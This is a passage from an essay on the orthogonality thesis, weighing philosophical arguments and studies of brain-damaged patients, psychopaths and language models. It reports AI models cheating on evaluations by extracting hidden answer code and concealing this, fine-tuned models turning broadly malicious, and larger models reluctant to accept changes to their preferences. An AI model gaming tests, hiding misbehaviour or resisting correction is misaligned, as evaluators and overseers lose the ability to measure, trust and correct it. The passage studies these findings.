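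Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we might think of a machine's goal as moving about as the machine revises it. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the machine could settle on almost any goal. If the Tall Order is true, it could settle on only one. Reflection could also rule out paperclips as a goal but leave the machine free to settle on any of a few dozen goals, some much better for people than others.

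Even a machine that found the true morality might not spare us. Bostrom considers the possibility that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure. Human brains are probably a very inefficient way to produce it. A superintelligence that acted on this theory would turn as much matter as it could, including our bodies, into something better suited to feeling pleasure. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests that people might keep the Milky Way while the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure.

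Müller and Cannon consider a second way to rescue the argument. The machine might see that its goal is wrong but have no motivation to change it, as people sometimes know what they should do and don't do it. They doubt that such insight without motivation is possible, and add that anyone who assumes it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis.

Dung thinks that this misreads the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom claimed that intelligence is independent of final goals, not of moral reasoning. A superintelligent machine might give better answers than anyone about what it ought to do, and write the best papers in ethics, while caring only about paperclips. On Dung's account, the orthogonality thesis already allows for moral insight without the motivation to act on it, so those who assume such insight haven't offered an alternative to the thesis.

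Internalists seem to have an answer to this, because they think nobody can sincerely judge an act to be required without being moved to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, slightly fewer than the 45% who favoured the opposite view. The two groups may not overlap much, since Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists.

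Dung argues that internalism wouldn't protect anyone even if it were true. A professor of moral philosophy might always say the right things about what people owe one another and never be moved by them. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do anything. She may use "ought" to mean what other people call required, or she may not fully grasp the concept. Similarly, a machine might announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalists would say that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung describes as "not comforting."

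This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that internalism will keep people safe, because internalism limits what we may call a moral judgement, not what a machine might do. It answers the capacity question less completely. If internalists are right, people can make moral judgements and the unmoved machine can't, so there is a cognitive task it can't do, unless producing the right sentences counts as doing it. McDowell would say something similar about the financial adviser who sees that the widow is lonely and feels nothing. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can reply that the machine lacks a motive, not knowledge. The two sides would then agree about everything the machine says and does, and disagree only about whether to call the missing motive a failure of intelligence.

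Dung also has to explain why people revise their final goals if superintelligent machines wouldn't. He suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't convincing, because it would make love, music and mathematics mere means of satisfying those drives, and hunger strikers show that people can put other ends above eating. More convincingly, he suggests that training might fix a machine's final goals by a process unrelated to how well it reasons, whereas in people the two may be connected.

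Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence could ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, but they don't show that asking would change the goal. For that, they would need a standard for judging ends that doesn't come from the ends an agent already has, and a reason to think the standard would motivate an agent that cared about none of the things people care about. Häggström needs to show that no such standard exists or that it wouldn't motivate the machine, and he says he can't rule out one that would.

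People who give up their goals are ambiguous evidence for Müller and Cannon's view, because people have many ends, which often conflict. A man who leaves a well-paid job because he has decided that the company does harm may have recognised something true about the job, or he may have disliked hurting people all along and only just noticed that he was doing it. A machine with one final goal and no other desires would be a clearer test.

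## What do studies of people and machines show?

Researchers have studied people whose conduct does not seem to match their intelligence, and AI systems whose behaviour changes while their test scores stay much the same. But nobody has yet tested a machine with one final goal, no other desires and the full range of human thought.

### The man who couldn't choose a restaurant

*Severe Disturbance of Higher Cognition after Bilateral Frontal Lobe Ablation* (Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, 1985) describes a patient known as EVR. He was a successful accountant with a stable marriage until, at 35, an operation for a brain tumour damaged both his frontal lobes. His IQ scores afterwards were still well above average, but he went into business with a man others had warned him about, and went bankrupt. He lost one job after another because he was late and disorganised, and two marriages ended in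 divorce. He could spend hours deciding where to eat, comparing menus and seating plans and driving past restaurants to see how busy they were. He also couldn't bring himself to throw away dead houseplants or broken fans.

Jeffrey Saver and Damasio (1991) later tested EVR's social reasoning. In one test he heard the beginning and end of a story, such as a quarrel between friends and their reconciliation, and had to supply the steps in between. He did this as well as healthy people. He could also predict the consequences of actions, and he reasoned about moral dilemmas at a normal level or better. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, apparently the same man, who listed many things a person might do in a given situation and then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

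Nothing in EVR's case suggests that he had started to want bad things. He wanted dinner and a job, but he was bad at getting them. Nadia is almost his opposite, since she always gets the card but her friends doubt that it is worth getting. EVR's case is better evidence on the concept question. If intelligence is skill in reaching goals, his IQ tests missed much of what he had lost.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) compared six patients with similar damage and ten healthy people in a gambling game in which players drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but carried fines so large that anyone who stayed with them lost money overall. Players who stayed with the other two, which paid only $50 a card, made a profit. Healthy players came to prefer the better decks. Three of the patients worked out which decks were bad and could explain why, but still tended to choose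 them.

These three patients seem to judge correctly without being moved by their judgement. But the bad decks had paid well at first, so the patients may have found it hard to give up an early preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) tested this by rearranging the cards so that the heavy losses came sooner. Patients with this kind of damage then chose about as well as healthy people.

### Clever people and poor reasoning

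In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Keith Stanovich and Richard West measured university students' cognitive ability by their scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. In seven studies, higher scorers were about as prone as lower scorers to many well-known errors. For example, they were just as likely to let money they had already spent affect a decision and to judge evidence by whether it suited their own side. Higher scorers did better on some other problems, including judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is hard to believe.

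Stanovich and West suggest that cognitive ability helps mainly when people notice that their first answer needs checking. This is consistent with a gap between how well people can reason and how well they usually do. For example, a woman who would spot the sunk-cost mistake in an exam question may still sit through a terrible play because the tickets were expensive.

The two abilities are more closely related than the 2008 paper might suggest. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later developed a long test of rational thinking, which they describe in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016). People's total scores correlated with their cognitive ability at about 0.7, which is high for psychology. Intelligence therefore predicts overall rational thinking fairly well, though it hardly predicts some particular errors.

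These results bear on the norm question, but only on the part that nearly everyone agrees about. The tests check whether people's choices are consistent and their beliefs well supported, and they show that a person can be intelligent without meeting those standards. They don't address whether someone who meets the standards could still have an end that isn't worth pursuing, and Nadia might well get full marks on the tests.

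In *A Route to Well-Being*, Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2013) studied something closer to Aristotle's practical wisdom. About 240 Americans read accounts of conflicts between groups and letters to an advice columnist about personal disputes, then predicted how each would develop. Raters gave higher scores for wise reasoning to people who considered other points of view, admitted the limits of what they knew, expected circumstances to change and looked for compromises. People with higher scores were more satisfied with their lives and had better relationships. These associations held after the researchers controlled for income, verbal ability and several personality traits. Intelligence test scores were not associated with well-being.

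The study can't show that wise reasoning makes people happier, because people whose lives are going well may find it easier to consider both sides of a quarrel. It also measured how people reason, not what they aim for. A confidence trickster has to take his victim's point of view, notice how little he knows about her and change his plans when she gets suspicious. These skills could also earn him a high score on this test. The study therefore supports adding something to IQ tests, but the addition could be another skill in finding means to one's ends.

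### Railton's hypothesis

Peter Railton (2020) proposes in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that if people learn to tell what matters morally in much the same way as they learn everything else, it might be hard to build a machine that had one ability without the other. As Dung quotes him, there may be a "root connection" between becoming responsive to evidence and becoming responsive to ethical features of a situation. If so, developers might not be able to remove the ethical part of a highly intelligent system without seriously damaging the rest. Railton is suggesting what to expect of systems that learn, and doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

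Railton's hypothesis bears on the capacity question because it predicts that people with severe moral deficits will also tend to have wider cognitive ones. He cites research on psychopaths, who are typically callous and manipulative and feel little guilt. Joseph Newman and David Kosson (1986), for example, had prisoners learn by trial and error which numbers to respond to. When a right response won money and a wrong one lost it, psychopathic prisoners responded to more of the wrong numbers than other prisoners did. They did as well as the others when the only incentive was to avoid losing money.

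Intelligence tests give Railton much less support. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) combined results from 48 samples and found almost no relation between psychopathy and general mental ability. Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019) reviewed 143 studies of psychopathy and other antisocial traits, and found a correlation of about −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence. Differences in intelligence therefore account for about half of one per cent of the differences in psychopathy.

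It is also unclear how badly psychopaths judge right and wrong. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) asked 109 prisoners which acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did. If psychopaths mostly know what is wrong and don't care, their moral understanding may be normal, like their intelligence. Their case would then be little evidence about whether moral understanding depends on general learning.

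A better test would be someone who had never learned to make moral judgements. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults who had suffered damage to the front of the brain before they were 16 months old. Both grew up in caring homes, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike EVR, who had learned about morality before his operation, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning. Yet they scored normally on tests of general intelligence. These cases seem to count heavily against Railton, but both adults also did badly in the gambling game, so they had trouble learning from rewards and punishments in general.

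The evidence therefore fits a modest version of the hypothesis, on which learning what is right and learning from consequences depend on some of the same abilities. It doesn't fit a stronger version, on which people who fail to learn morality also do badly at vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles. Two patients are too few to settle the question, and a connection that exists in human brains might not exist in machines.

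### Counting cheating as success

Developers have long known about reward misspecification, in which a system scores highly on its stated objective without achieving its designers' purpose. For example, a program playing a video game may go round in circles collecting points. The same gap between score and purpose now makes it hard to judge how capable leading AI systems are.

In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and it estimates a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It counts as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment or use of methods that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted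 hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts. If it counts them as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours. If it counts them as successes, the time horizon is over 270 hours. If it excludes them, the time horizon is 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, but it loses the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

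This is a problem for defining intelligence as success in reaching goals. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, a system would get credit for earning its reward by finding the answer key, but METR wanted to know whether the model could write the software. Someone has to decide whether the goal was to earn the reward or to write the software before anyone can say how good the model is at reaching it.

We can't tell from the figures what GPT-5.6 Sol values, if it values anything. A student who takes the answers from a teacher's desk may care only about marks, be terrified of his parents, or think that finding the answers was part of the exercise. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, and says it mainly tested what the model could do, rather than what it was inclined to do.

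METR also reports, based partly on incidents OpenAI described to it, that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. That suggests the model could predict that people would object. But a system could have a reason to hide its cheating whatever its goal, if getting caught would make it less likely to succeed.

### Bad code and broad malice

If developers could change a system's goals without changing its abilities, that would be better evidence on whether the two depend on each other. Jan Betley and colleagues came across something like this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they gave the finished model further training, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw the user didn't know about. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even argued for the eradication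 of humanity. Training on the same kind of code didn't have this effect when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class.

Training a model on bad advice can also make it misbehave more broadly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. They also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misbehaviour completely.

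In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of examples each. They tested each model for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice, leaving out questions from the field it had trained on. They also tested the models on science, arithmetic and following instructions to measure how their abilities changed.

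Each score is the amount a model got worse divided by the most it could have got worse. If a model deceived people in 10% of its answers before training and 37% afterwards, it got worse by 27 points out of a possible 90, so its score is 0.3. The table shows the averages for four of the eight models.

| Model | Increase in bad behaviour (0 to 1) | Change in tested ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
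| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Llama and Qwen3-8B are the most interesting cases because they behaved much worse but scored about as well as before. In six of the eight models, average ability changed by no more than 1.7 points. Ministral lost more, so some of its bad answers may only reflect reduced competence. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method reached less of its unusual architecture.

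All eight models, including Llama and Qwen3-8B, gave coherent answers less often after training, and Qwen3-8B's rate fell by more than 26 percentage points. Domingues and colleagues scored behaviour only on the coherent answers. They also trained each model only once on each set of examples and used other language models to judge the answers, so the exact figures could change if someone repeated the work.

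These results seem to go against part of Railton's hypothesis. He suggested that developers couldn't easily remove a system's responsiveness to ethical features without serious damage to its other abilities, but a few thousand examples of bad code or bad advice made models behave far worse while barely lowering their test scores. However, if 200 harmless examples can restore good behaviour, training on the bad examples probably hadn't removed what the model knew about right and wrong. The models had also learned most of what they know before that training, so the experiments don't show that a system could have become so capable without learning about morality.

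The choice of tests also matters for the capacity question. Domingues and colleagues didn't test whether a model can tell if a plan is worth carrying out, which is the ability in dispute. A model may have become worse at this even if it can still do arithmetic and answer science questions. Their results support the claim that a model can keep several useful abilities while its conduct gets much worse, which is narrower than Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

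### Do language models have coherent preferences?

We don't know whether models have ends, which makes it harder to say that training has changed them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for ends in 23 language models by giving them choices between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a ceramic mug to stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They asked about each pair they used 20 times, ten in each order. They then fitted a utility function to a model's choices and checked how well it predicted the same model's other choices.

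The predictions were right 92% of the time for GPT-4o and about 50% of the time for a program that answered at random. The fit was generally better for more capable models, and it correlated at about 0.76 with scores on a widely used test of academic knowledge. The largest models also hardly ever had circular preferences like Tom's preferences about flats.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow. They also report that larger models were less willing to accept future changes to their preferences. This resembles the goal preservation that Bostrom predicts, but the models only answered questions about which outcomes they preferred, and their answers did nothing to protect those preferences. The same researchers fine-tuned a small model to agree with a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement from 73.2% to 90.6%.

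One criticism is that the questions forced the models to choose, so they had to give an answer even if they had no preference. Mazeika and colleagues had found that models seemed to value people from some countries above others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compares answers about different countries with and without a neutral option. Without one, a similar ranking of countries appeared, which the paper treats as a limitation of the method.

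Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, accept that models have some preferences but doubt that these are consistent with one another. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each statement slightly better than the last in one respect. For example, a ladder might describe a charity giving clean water to 10 people, then 100, then 1,000, and so on. If a model chooses the version with 100 people over a new museum in 12 trials out of 20, it should choose the version with 1,000 people over the museum at least as often. The researchers compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed alternatives and counted the cases in which a model never chose a better step less often than a worse one.

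This happened in only 59.5% of cases on average across 16 versions of various models. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. With reasoning switched off, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning before answering raised all three scores, and the smallest then did better than the largest had done without reasoning.

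This test is demanding because one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure, and many people would fail it too. The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. Ajayi and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt that these models have a precise utility function, but much weaker reason to doubt that they have preferences at all.

Models behave somewhat more like Mazeika and colleagues' description when they have to do what they choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, then made them answer it. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A (a correlation of −0.67). The trend was weaker when the researchers excluded models that tended to choose an option by its position, and it nearly disappeared for a set of office tasks.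 The models also had preferences their developers probably hadn't intended. They chose abstract, reflective questions over practical ones, and avoided questions whose honest answers the asker wouldn't want to hear.

An agent can choose one outcome over another without working harder to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first identified which outcomes each of seven models preferred. They then had the models compete at writing tasks, such as an essay or a grant proposal, and promised that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the model's work won. Judges who didn't know what the sponsor had promised compared the results. Work done for an outcome the model preferred won 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

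The models could do better than they had been doing. When Zhou and Ackerman told them how important it was to do well, the resulting work won 76.8% of the time. So a model can rank outcomes consistently without trying harder for the ones it ranks highest. Models did produce worse work when winning would pay for something harmful, but developers had probably trained them to avoid those outcomes. A person who said she would much rather save a thousand lives than ten, but put the same effort into either, might still mean it, perhaps because she thinks a professional always works to the same standard. But if the preference never affected what she did, we would begin to wonder whether it was an end of hers.

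### Fixed ends and general ability

None of these studies tested a system known to have both fixed final ends and fully general ability. People have general ability, but they have many ends and sometimes give them up. AlphaZero's objective is always to win, but it can only play board games. Language models can do many tasks, but nobody knows whether they have final ends, and a little more training can change what they seem to prefer.

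The missing experiment would be hard to design. Suppose a company trains a system only to make paperclips, and the system turns out to be good at everything, including advising a school on whether its aims make sense. For this to answer the capacity question, the trainers would need to know that the system still wanted paperclips and hadn't come to care about giving good advice. Its advice might be exactly the same either way, so they would have to look inside the system for the goal. Researchers can already find a pattern that makes a model behave like a villain, but finding a final end and showing that it can't change would be much harder.

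If the system advised the school badly, its trainers would also have to rule out ordinary causes, such as too little information about schools. They could train a second system the same way, except that it could revise its ends, and compare the two. Even a clear difference would not settle the norm question.
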